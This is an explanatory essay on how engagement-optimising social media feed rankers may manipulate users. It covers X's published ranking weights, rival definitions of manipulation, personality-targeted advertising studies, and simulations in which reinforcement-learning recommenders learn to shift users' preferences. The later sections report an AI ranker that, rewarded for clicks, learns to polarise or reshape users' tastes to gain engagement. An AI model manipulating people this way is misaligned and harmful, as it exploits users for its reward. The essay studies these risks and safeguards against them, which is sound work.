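# How engagement-optimising feeds can manipulate their users: variable rewards, emotional contagion and techniques from game design

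## How does a feed decide what to show, and when does that count as manipulation?

A social media feed is the running list of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Early feeds mostly listed friends' posts, newest first. Now a feed-ranking system, or ranker, scores candidate posts for each user and determines which appear and in what order. The ranker's operator is the company or person that controls it and gains from what users do. Most large operators rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning activity that software can measure, such as viewing time, likes, comments, shares and return visits.

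Critics accuse engagement-optimising feeds of manipulating people. They compare the unpredictable supply of good posts to slot machine payouts. They also warn that feeds spread moods between users, which psychologists call emotional contagion, and they point to streaks and counters that designers took from games. Each charge needs its own evidence, but all of them depend on what "manipulation" means, and philosophers define it in several incompatible ways. Whether a feed counts as manipulative also depends on what its software computes.

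### From 1,700 posts to one screen

X (formerly Twitter) offers the clearest public view of a working ranking system because it has released much of its code, first in 2023, again in 2025 and repeatedly during 2026. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished screen to the components that supply it.

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. X (2026) explains in the notes to its May release that it finds the strangers' posts with two neural networks. One condenses the user's past likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts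 and posts that are too old.

Next, a larger model, which X adapted from the language model Grok, estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each candidate post. Most are actions such as liking, replying or lingering, but four express displeasure ("not interested", mute, block and report). X has removed nearly all its hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, so the estimates depend heavily on what the user has done before.

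The software multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the results into one score and sorts the candidates. The model scores each post independently, so sorting by score alone could fill a screen with one author's posts. A further step therefore re-orders the list. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the code that X published on 13 August 2026, describes the rules for this step. The software lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and moves similar posts apart. It also places advertisements between posts.

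The system then adds what the user does with the feed to the history it uses for its next predictions. Meta's own description of Facebook's feed, *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026), says that the models and their inputs change frequently "as the system learns and improves over time". A user who pauses on a video tonight may get a slightly different feed tomorrow, whatever the reason for the pause.

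### What goes into the score

The formula at the centre of all this is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability or amount)

The sum includes every reaction the operator counts, and "amount" applies to reactions measured in quantities, such as seconds of viewing. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the prediction and the weight differ in kind. The prediction can be right or wrong, while the weight is the operator's judgement of what a reaction is worth.

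An invented example shows how much depends on that judgement. A ranker is choosing between a friend's photo and a provocative post by a stranger to fill one slot. In the last two rows, the operator has also asked some users whether posts were "worth your time" and trained a model to predict the answer.

| Term and weight | Friend's photo | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Like, weight 1 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
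| Comment, weight 15 | 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 | 0.08 × 15 = 1.20 |
| Seconds of viewing, weight 0.02 | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 | 15 × 0.02 = 0.30 |
| Score | 0.51 | 1.55 |
| "Worth your time", weight 3 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.80 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 |
| Score with the survey term | 2.31 | 1.85 |

On engagement alone, the provocation scores three times as high as the photo, and 1.20 of its 1.55 points come from comments. It scores so high because someone decided that a comment was worth fifteen likes, even though no rule explicitly favours provocations. Adding the survey term puts the photo first, although the posts and the forecasts of likes, comments and viewing are unchanged. Any survey weight above 2.08 would have done the same.

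Real formulas have more terms. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula in which a comment counts three times as much as a like, a share counts ten times as much as a like, and suspected clickbait subtracts ten. Large operators do not rank on engagement alone.

The weights X actually uses are public and change over time. Li and Gao give three from the 2023 formula, and Antipov lists those of August 2026. The only source for newer weights is a thread on X, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick went through a release from some time after 24 November with the help of the AI model Claude. The last column deserves less trust than the others because it relies on one user's reading of a large codebase.

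| Predicted reaction | 2023, from Li and Gao | August 2026, from Antipov | After 24 November 2026, from Mick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | no figure |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between mutual followers |
| Share by copied link | no figure | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | no figure | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | no figure | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | no figure | −234 | −234 |

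A reply counted as much as 27 likes in 2023 and as much as ten by August 2026. The penalty for "not interested" has grown, but the weight of a like has grown faster, so the penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86.

The weights, including the large negative ones, multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of times it happens. After the August release, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose a post has a 0.1 chance of a like and a 0.0001 chance of a report. The predicted like adds 0.05 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts about 0.023.

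In the code X published in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer counted thirteen places where the running software depended on a model, list or setting that X had withheld, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release supplied much of what was missing, including the weights and the code that trains the prediction model. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code. X's stated aim, as Social Media Today quotes it, was to let people check "whether a platform is limiting their reach". This helps authors more than readers who wonder what the feed does to them.

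### Where the operator's interest and the user's part

Operators like X and Meta offer the feed for free and sell places in it to advertisers. X's published score has no term for money, but the longer people scroll, the more posts they pass and the more places there are to sell. Suppose an operator inserts one advertisement after every five posts (an invented figure). A user who stops after 60 posts has passed 12 advertisements, and one who goes on to 100 has passed 20. The operator can sell those eight extra places whether the user enjoyed the last 40 posts or later regretted the time spent on them.

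Users' and operators' interests coincide much of the time, because a dull feed is no use to either. Operators also have a reason to avoid annoying users, who may leave. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula, since it lets users improve their own feeds by marking what they don't want. But this only works when users report their dislike at the time. If someone watches for an hour without pressing anything and regrets it the next morning, the system has still recorded an hour of engagement.

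What people do can therefore differ from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The user may like such videos and want more. Or the video may have caught their eye even though they hated it or think such videos are a waste of time. Or a spouse may have started talking while the video kept playing. The log shows the same twelve seconds in each case. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their choices alone, and a ranker often has to rely on behaviour that isn't even a choice.

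Surveys alone don't solve the problem. Many users never answer them, and the results depend on the wording. The operator in the invented example could have asked many questions other than "worth your time", and it also decides how much weight the answers get.

### Rival definitions of manipulation

Whether any of this amounts to manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four axes along which existing definitions differ, rather than offering a single definition.

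The first is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram, in which the incentive exists if a path runs from the system's action, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward. A system may have an incentive but never act on it because it lacks the data or capacity.

Intent is harder to define. On one account, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning, in some sense, how its behaviour serves an objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and makes no claim about machine minds. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) suggests that influence is non-accidental when someone intends it or when a social or technical function explains it. On that view, the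 influence of YouTube's recommender on viewing time is no accident, because the recommender optimises for engagement, even if nobody intended any particular instance of that influence.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, in which the person is aware of the influence and either accepts it (persuasion) or does not (coercion).

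Carroll and colleagues cite a comparative definition of harm, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is hard to apply to feeds because "without it" could mean a chronological feed, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the answer can depend on which baseline is used.

Brown argues that a feed wrongs people when it steers them away from the desires they endorse on reflection, whether or not it manipulates them. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished such desires from those that simply arise in us. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. On this account, people are true to themselves when they act on the desires they endorse. Manipulation can steer them away from those desires, but a ranker can also do so openly and without a plan, by treating every click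 as evidence of what the user wants. Brown concludes that today's recommenders pull people from their endorsed desires "by design". That seems too strong for a formula that heavily penalises unwelcome posts or includes a survey term, though it is fair for one built only on clicks and viewing time.

### A guitar lesson, a clickbait title and a sleepless night

A feed might show someone learning the guitar a lesson from an unknown teacher, which the learner watches to the end and is glad to have seen. The operator had an incentive to show it, the choice was not accidental, and the learner does not know why it appeared. Three of the four axes are therefore present to some degree, and only harm is missing. Some researchers prefer a definition that leaves out harm because harm is so hard to judge, but under that definition this recommendation would count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues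 object that software that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn would count too. Under Brown's test, the guitar recommendation is not manipulation, because the learner endorses the wish to play.

It also applies to bigger changes. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines. The influence was considerable and she couldn't see how it worked, but it helped her to understand herself. Brown warns that people who don't know why they are being shown something may draw the wrong conclusion about who they are.

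One of Brown's examples of clickbait, borrowed from other philosophers, is "she was famous in the 90s, see what she looks like now". A ranker that rewards clicks tends to show such titles. On the four axes this is a weak case of manipulation, because the trick is obvious, many readers recognise it as they click, and they lose perhaps half a minute. On Brown's view, the title wrongs a reader slightly if they would rather not be the kind of person who clicks, but serves a reader who likes celebrity gossip. This matches how people talk about clickbait, but it leaves an operator with no general rule for treating a title the same way for every user.

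In a less innocent, hypothetical case, a user sleeps badly. The platform records that after two in the morning this user watches videos about illness to the end and seldom closes the app, so the ranker supplies more of them at that hour, although no engineer has written a rule about insomnia. Operators can have the data for this kind of ranking. Brown cites a leaked Facebook document according to which the company could detect when young people felt "stressed" or "defeated", but the document does not show that Facebook's ranker used this capability.

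The accounts agree in this case. The incentive is clear, and the user doesn't know that the hour matters. Lost sleep is a harm against almost any baseline. Intent is the only axis in doubt, and the doubt disappears if intent requires only a function, not a plan. Brown's test gives the same answer, since the user wants to sleep and endorses that wish.

If the case continues for a year, the user may give up on sleep, come to look forward to the night-time videos and defend them when asked. This would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the ranker's choices. The feed would then pass Brown's test, because the user's desire and endorsement match again. This seems to me the most serious weakness in his account, and it is worst when the influence has been most effective. As a partial remedy, Carroll and colleagues mention asking people beforehand how they would like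 to change and afterwards whether they approve. They suggest that Meta could ask its users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and they note the conflict of interest if the answer is "less".

### Can anyone say what "covert" means?

Covertness, one of the four axes, is hard to define because users can know more or less about a ranker. They may not know that one exists, or they may know it exists but not what it predicts, or know what it predicts but not that the time of day affects the result. If a feed is covert whenever users don't fully understand it, then every feed is covert, including the one with the guitar lesson, and even to its operator, since engineers don't fully understand their models either. Hardly any feed is covert if users only need to know that software picks the posts. Carroll and colleagues concede that no answer seems to hold in every context. Researchers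 can't settle the matter by asking users either, because a question such as "did you notice the feed changing your mood?" encourages people to say yes.

One can reply that the risk exists even without an agreed definition of manipulation. An engagement score has terms for likes, replies and seconds spent, but none for how the post obtained them. Unless someone has trained the ranker to avoid covert means, nothing in the score stops it from using them where they work. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point when they write that, without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally. This argument concerns what could happen and does not show that any ranker has manipulated people. The objection also returns in another form, because training a ranker to avoid covert means would require measuring covertness first.

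A rougher test may be enough for most purposes: whether the influence would still work if the user were told about it. A guitarist shown a lesson would respond to it in the same way after learning why it appeared. But the effect on an insomniac might well weaken if the feed said, "we show you these because you can't stop watching them at this hour". Clickbait still partly works on people who know what it is doing, so a definition of manipulation can't depend only on hidden workings. It must also allow for influence that gets past a person's judgement in full view.

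Manipulation can be defined as influence that a system has an incentive to exert, that works covertly or bypasses a person's judgement, and that serves someone else's ends. This definition doesn't require anyone to have planned the influence, so it can cover a ranking system that learned by itself to exploit users' sleepless hours. It also doesn't require harm, so manipulation and harm have to be shown separately.

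## In what ways can a feed influence people for its operator's benefit?

An operator that wants more from its users, such as more time or another purchase, can change four things: which posts people see, when rewards such as likes reach them, how the app displays other people's reactions, and how easy it is to stop. Engineers control which posts people see mainly through the ranking formula, while designers make stopping easier or harder through buttons, menus and default settings.

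Sorting strategies by lever is better than sorting them by psychological effect because outsiders can check which levers a feed uses. Anyone can see whether a video starts by itself, but envy is much harder to observe. A regulator can also order an operator to change how videos start.

The table describes how each strategy is supposed to work, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. A "no" in the last column doesn't rule out manipulation.

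| Strategy | Lever | Psychological regularity | What the operator gains | Must anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing an unrepresentative sample of opinion | Selection | People judge how common a view is by how often they meet it | Reactions, or support for a view it favours | Only if the operator has picked the view |
| Showing enviable lives and bodies | Selection | People judge themselves against others | Viewing time, and posts from people keeping up | No |
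| Fitting an appeal to a personality | Selection | People respond more to messages that suit them | Clicks, and sales for advertisers | No, though advertisers may |
| Choosing a friendly or hostile audience for a user's posts | Selection | People repeat what earns approval | More posts of the kind that draws reactions | No |
| Spreading moods | Selection | Emotions move towards those that others express | Longer or more active use | No |
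| Favouring hostile posts | Selection | Anger prompts people to reply and share | Comments and shares | No |
| Shifting tastes through repetition | Selection | People can come to want what they see often | Users who are easier to predict | No |
| Making rewards unpredictable | Timing | People keep repeating an action that pays off irregularly | Scrolling and return visits | Only if the operator holds rewards back |
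| Counting likes and followers | Display of reactions | People seek approval and copy one another | More posts and reactions | Someone designs the counter, perhaps without foreseeing its effects |
| Reminding people what they are missing | Display of reactions, selection | People dislike being left out | Return visits | Not for the posts, but someone designs the reminders |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Interface | People carry on until something interrupts them | Viewing time | Someone must build them |
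| Streaks | Interface | People hate losing what they have built up | Daily visits | Someone must build them |
| Repeated prompts and buried settings | Interface | People take the easiest option | Permissions, data and fewer departures | Usually |

### Earlier taxonomies

Robbins (2021), in *Performing the Platform*, a report for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, sorted manipulation on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube into six kinds: interface tricks, content moderation, algorithmic curation, ad targeting, "psychosocial manipulation" through likes and other forms of validation, and "self-manipulation", in which users reshape their own posts to suit the algorithm. Including self-manipulation was an advance, because people who post are as open to influence as people who scroll. But Robbins has no category for the spread of moods, and defines manipulation by the manipulator's aim.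 That definition fits a designer who hides the privacy settings better than it fits a ranking algorithm.

In a 2018 essay, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, described how feeds could be used for psychological control. An algorithm designed to make users adopt a particular view could associate it with a group they identify with, or show their posts mainly to people who will applaud that view and attack opposing ones. It could also show users a biased sample of what others think, or choose arguments that have worked on similar people. These methods all depend on selecting posts and audiences. Chollet's list leaves out autoplay, notifications and other features that keep people in the app whatever they believe. It also assumes that the algorithm has a target opinion to promote, which is not part of an engagement score.

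Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, started from decision theory. They treat the user as someone who picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its value to the user)

Each kind of influence acts on a different part of this calculation. Coercion removes actions from the list, as when a user can't skip an advertisement. Deception leads the user to misjudge what an action will bring, and Burr and colleagues give clickbait as an example. Trading offers the user something that benefits both sides. Nudging exploits mental shortcuts, for or against the user's interests. Over months, the software may also change the user's beliefs, which alters the probabilities, or wants, which alters the values. Burr and colleagues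 put behavioural addiction in this last group.

The scheme is the most precise of the three, but applying it requires knowing what the user values. Autoplay is a trade for someone who wants the next episode and a harmful nudge for someone who wants to sleep. The scheme also models only one program and one person, with no separate role for the other users whose likes and quarrels make a feed social.

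Other authors have taken a broader view. In *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) listed four challenges that internet users face: manipulative design, algorithmic filtering, false information and distraction. They aimed to help people resist, so they wrote less about what operators gain. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) distinguished a system's effects on behaviour from its effects on a person's emotional life, and single exposures from effects that build up over months. A list of methods of influence misses the second distinction, because showing someone ten sad videos in one evening uses the same method as showing them ten a night for a year.

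### Enviable lives

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people judge their abilities and opinions partly by comparing themselves with others. A feed gives them people to compare themselves with. Suppose a user follows 300 people, each of whom spends two weeks a year on holiday. On an average day, about 12 of them are away. If beach photos get more likes than photos of a commute, a ranker may fill the first screen with posts from those 12, making it look as if everyone is on holiday even though every photo is genuine.

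Robbins points out that mundane posts earn few reactions, so users learn to post selectively and present an idealised life. The ranker then picks the most engaging of these posts.

Robbins also cites a study by the research group AlgorithmWatch of what Instagram showed to volunteers. Posts with pictures of women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear in their feeds, and posts with bare-chested men 28% more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear. The study could not establish why. Instagram's software might have responded to the volunteers' own tastes or applied a general rule about what people look at.

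An operator profits from envy if people keep looking at what they envy or post flattering pictures in reply, but envy could just as well drive people away. The effect on users also varies. Robbins reports that Britain's Royal Society for Public Health ranked Instagram the worst platform for young people because of its association with anxiety, depression, bullying and fear of missing out. But Robbins also cites research in which browsing Facebook briefly raised people's self-esteem and then weakened their self-control. It also linked heavier Facebook use to binge eating and credit card debt, though people with little self-control may simply use Facebook more.

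Instagram tested hiding like counts in seven countries to "depressurize" the app, as its executives put it. In 2021 it let users choose whether to hide the counts. Hiding them removes a number that people can compare, but the ranker can still put beach photos first.

### Fear of missing out

Fear of missing out is the worry that others are enjoying something without you. A post can trigger it, as when someone sees photos of a party and wonders why nobody invited them. Being away from the app can also trigger it, and this form is more useful to an operator because opening the app relieves the worry.

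Designers can strengthen the fear of missing out by making things scarce or by hinting at news. Instagram's "stories" disappear after a day, so a user who stays away for a weekend will miss some of them. Robbins describes Facebook alerting users to a message that turns out not to exist, which is plainly deceptive. Disappearing posts are harder to judge, since many people like to post things that won't stay online for years.

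Sometimes the fear is accurate. If a whole class arranges its parties in one app, a pupil who deletes it will miss parties. The pupil is judging the situation correctly, so this is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Burr and colleagues describe a similar question in a German antitrust case, in which regulators considered whether Facebook was using the fear of social isolation to extort consent to its data collection, or whether users remained free to refuse its terms. The operator's power in such cases comes from the number of people who already use the app, so changing the ranking formula would not remove it.

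### Making a view look common

Few people know what share of the public holds a given opinion. They estimate it partly from how often they meet the opinion, and a feed can distort that sample without showing a single false post. Let *p* be the share of available posts that express a view, and let *r* be how many times likelier the ranker is to show such a post than any other. Then

share of the feed = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

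If 30% of posts express a view and the ranker treats all posts alike, those posts make up 30% of the feed. If the ranker is twice as likely to show them as other posts, they make up 46%, and if it is three times as likely, 56%. They become a majority of the feed when the ranker is more than 2.33 times as likely to show them.

In Chollet's scenario, the operator chooses which view to promote. A feed can also favour a view without anyone choosing it, because posts that attract more replies score higher whichever side they are on. Enthusiasts also post more often than people who are mildly opposed, so *p* itself may be well above the share of people who agree. Because the ranker personalises its predictions, one person can see a majority for an opinion while their neighbour sees a majority against it.

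Like counts have a related flaw. A post with 4,000 likes looks popular, but the count leaves out everyone who saw it and scrolled past. People respond to such numbers. Robbins mentions an experiment in which teenagers were significantly more likely to like a photo if other people had liked it.

Liking a photo is very different from changing an opinion, though. Biased sampling changes people's minds only if they fail to correct for how the feed chose the posts and then move towards what they believe is the majority view. They may discount what they see online, or know from colleagues and opinion polls that it isn't typical. People who believe they are outnumbered may also keep quiet without changing their minds. Their silence would still distort the feed, because their posts would be missing from the sample that everyone else sees.

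### Fitting the appeal to the personality

An outgoing person and a shy one may buy the same cosmetics for different reasons, so an advertiser may sell more by giving each a different reason. Platforms have the data to try this. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, an algorithm given 300 of someone's Facebook likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can.

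Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested targeting by personality in three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used likes instead. From a database of people who had taken a personality test, they learned, for example, that fans of "Stargate" tended to be introverted and fans of "Making People Laugh" extraverted. They then aimed advertisements at people who had a like associated with a particular trait.

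For the cosmetics and the crossword app, the researchers showed each audience two advertisements, one written for its personality and one for the opposite personality. For the puzzle game, they wrote a calmer message ("Phew! Hard day?") for an introverted audience and compared it with the company's usual one, which promised "intense action".

| Product | Trait | People reached | Sales or installs per 100,000, tailored ad | Sales or installs per 100,000, other ad | Odds ratio |
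|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 | 1.54 |
| Crossword app | Openness to experience | 84,176 | 661 | 507 | 1.31 |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 374 | 324 | 1.15 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 50% more purchases comes from the cosmetics campaign. That is about one extra sale for every 19,000 people reached. Matching made no difference to clicks in that campaign, but it did in the other two. For the crossword app, the benefit came mainly from people low in openness, who prefer the familiar. Among people high in openness, the difference was not statistically significant.

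Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software chooses which people in that audience see each advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. The software might have shown the extraverted advertisement to the extraverts who shop most and the introverted one to other extraverts. Sales would then differ even if the wording had no effect.

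In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues conceded that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but considered them highly unlikely to explain these results. The design of the first two campaigns gives this view some support. If extraverts bought more cosmetics overall, both advertisements would have sold better to extraverts. To produce the observed pattern, Facebook's software would have had to find better customers for each advertisement within its intended audience. But the software is designed to find the right people for each advertisement, so it might have done this. The third campaign is weaker evidence still, because the calmer message may have been a better advertisement, although the researchers report further analysis against that explanation. The experiments show that tailored advertisements delivered by Facebook sold more, but not how much of the gain came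 from the tailoring.

Language models have since made tailored messages easy to write, and researchers can test them in surveys without going through an advertising platform. Several of these tests suggest that tailoring works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people saw an iPhone advertisement that ChatGPT had written for extraverts. They were willing to pay $33 more for the phone with each additional standard deviation of extraversion. The corresponding estimate for openness was $19, but it was too uncertain to count as a finding.

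*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three studies with 1,767 participants in total. Participants also found political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements were matched to their openness, even when a pop-up warned them about the targeting.

These political studies asked people how persuasive an advertisement was, rather than measuring whether it persuaded them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which used the same kind of rating in four British studies, defends the method with a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation.

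Other tests have found that tailored messages have little advantage over a good message written for everyone. The University of Oxford (2024) described an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages influenced people because of their general quality. Kobi Hackenburg, one of the researchers, suggested that tailoring text may not be very effective, or that GPT-4 may have been bad at it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a much larger political study, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, in which further training and better prompts made models more persuasive.

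*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast when comparing models with human advertising writers. When the advertisements were matched to personality, participants chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. When the advertisements used general appeals, such as citing an authority or saying that everyone agrees, participants chose the model's version 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, so the contrast is only suggestive.

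How accurately messages are tailored may explain some of the disagreement. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Some apparent benefits of tailoring may therefore come from mismatched messages doing badly rather than matched ones doing well. Matz and colleagues compared only matched and mismatched messages for the cosmetics and the crossword app, so their results can't separate the two effects. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the evidence on tailoring as divided.

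A feed's ranking algorithm seldom writes anything, but it tailors what each user sees to their own history. This is more individual than sorting people by one trait, so weak results for personality targeting don't show that ranking is weak too. But a feed can hold people's attention without persuading them, as when someone watches a hundred videos about a diet and never tries it.

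## Can a ranking algorithm learn to exploit people without being told to?

A ranking algorithm can learn to change its users even if nobody tells it to. This happens when the changes make users engage more and training rewards the algorithm for the increase. Whether it learns to do this therefore depends largely on how far into the future training counts the engagement that follows a recommendation.

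Many ranking algorithms score each post only by the user's predicted reactions to that post. A video may change what someone wants next month, but this doesn't affect its score, so training doesn't favour videos for changing what people want.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error on a whole sequence of decisions. The software acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total. In a feed, the action is a post or a screen of posts, and the reward might be a click or a minute of viewing. The total usually has this form:

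total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward now, r₂ is the next one, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reaction matters. If γ is close to 1, next month's viewing counts almost as much as tonight's, so the ranker is also rewarded for anything it does tonight that increases viewing next month.

### When provocation starts to pay

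In an invented example, a user at first watches balanced posts for 4 minutes a session and provocative posts for 3. Three provocative sessions change the user, who from then on watches provocative posts for 8 minutes a session.

| Sessions counted | Always balanced | Always provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 40 | 65 |

A one-step ranker compares 4 with 3 in every session and never provokes the user. A ranker that maximises the total over four or more sessions provokes the user from the start. Neither has a rule about provocation, and both may predict the user's reactions perfectly.

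If future viewing is discounted by a factor γ per session and there is no final session, balanced posts are worth 4/(1 − γ) and provocative ones (3 + 5γ³)/(1 − γ). Provocative posts are worth more when 5γ³ exceeds 1, or γ is above about 0.585. At that value, a minute of viewing seven sessions from now counts for about 2% of a minute now, so provocative posts can score higher even when the ranker gives distant sessions little weight.

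To discover the gain, the long-run ranker still needs some users to go through three provocative sessions. Suppose it tries provocative posts at random in 5% of sessions. One new user in 8,000 will then see them in each of their first three sessions. On a service with a billion users, that is 125,000 people to learn from.

The one-step ranker can also do harm. It isn't rewarded for changing the user, but if something else does, such as links from a friend, it will show provocative posts from then on because they now hold the user's attention for 8 minutes instead of 4. This reinforces the change.

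### Tampering with the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study the long-run incentive with causal diagrams like those in the four-axis account of manipulation. In their diagrams, the path to reward passes through the user's interests, and the software can affect those interests without representing them.

Researchers use the term "user tampering" for a ranker influencing people's interests to get more engagement later, and they distinguish having the opportunity to tamper from actually doing it. A trained ranker tampers if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if posts never affected people's later interests. This definition is exact, but nobody can check it on a real platform, because that would require observing what the training would have produced under that condition. Researchers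 can, however, apply its logic in a simulation.

The simulation had five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The ranker made 30 recommendations to each user, and its only reward was clicks.

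With left-wing users, the ranker spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half and gained extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the articles could not polarise, got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of the ranker's training.

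Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned about as many clicks as the tampering policy, so an operator could have avoided the tampering and lost very few clicks. Yet every time they repeated the training, it produced the tampering policy.

### A trust region for changing tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step and long-run rankers on simulated users. Each user's tastes were represented as a direction, like a compass bearing, and all users began near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near certain other bearings chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. Tastes also drifted towards whatever the user expected the feed to offer.

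The long-run ranker gathered users' tastes into one small region, far from where they had started. The one-step ranker pushed in the same direction but less strongly.

The researchers then added a safeguard. Nobody can list every good way for a person to change, so they proposed naming a few changes that seem safe and penalising a ranker for straying far from them. These "safe shifts" define a trust region. One reference point is the user's initial tastes. The other is the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no ranker at all. In training, the ranker's score becomes

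engagement by current tastes + *a* × engagement by initial tastes + *b* × engagement by random-feed tastes

The last two terms ask how much the user would have enjoyed the same posts with tastes the ranker had not altered. The experiment gave all three equal weight. (The sums differ slightly from their parts because of rounding.)

| Ranker | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
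|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with safeguard | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with safeguard | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run ranker got clearly the most engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. The safeguard reversed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is lower than the plain one-step ranker's engagement, so an operator would need a reason other than engagement to adopt the safeguard.

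These figures depend on the designers knowing how tastes change, which no operator does. The researchers therefore trained a second model to infer users' tastes from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. A safeguarded ranker trained against that model scored 15.52 when they tested it on the original simulated users, almost as well as before. The model was much less reliable as a warning system. It estimated the sum for an unsafeguarded long-run ranker at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

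Whether the safeguard works also depends on the weights. Suppose that, in the invented example, a random feed would have left the user's tastes alone. A provocative session is always worth 3 minutes by the original tastes, even once the user watches for 8. With equal weights, ten balanced sessions score 120 and ten provocative ones score 125, so the ranker still chooses the provocative ones. If *a* and *b* are equal, the safeguard works over ten sessions only if both are above 1.25, and over an unlimited number only if both are above 2.

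A trust region also penalises changes that people welcome. Someone who takes up the guitar and wants harder lessons each month has moved away from both reference points. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this problem for any method that scores recommendations by an old model of the user. In their example, a person who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed would still see little political content.

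### Ordering a ranker to move opinions

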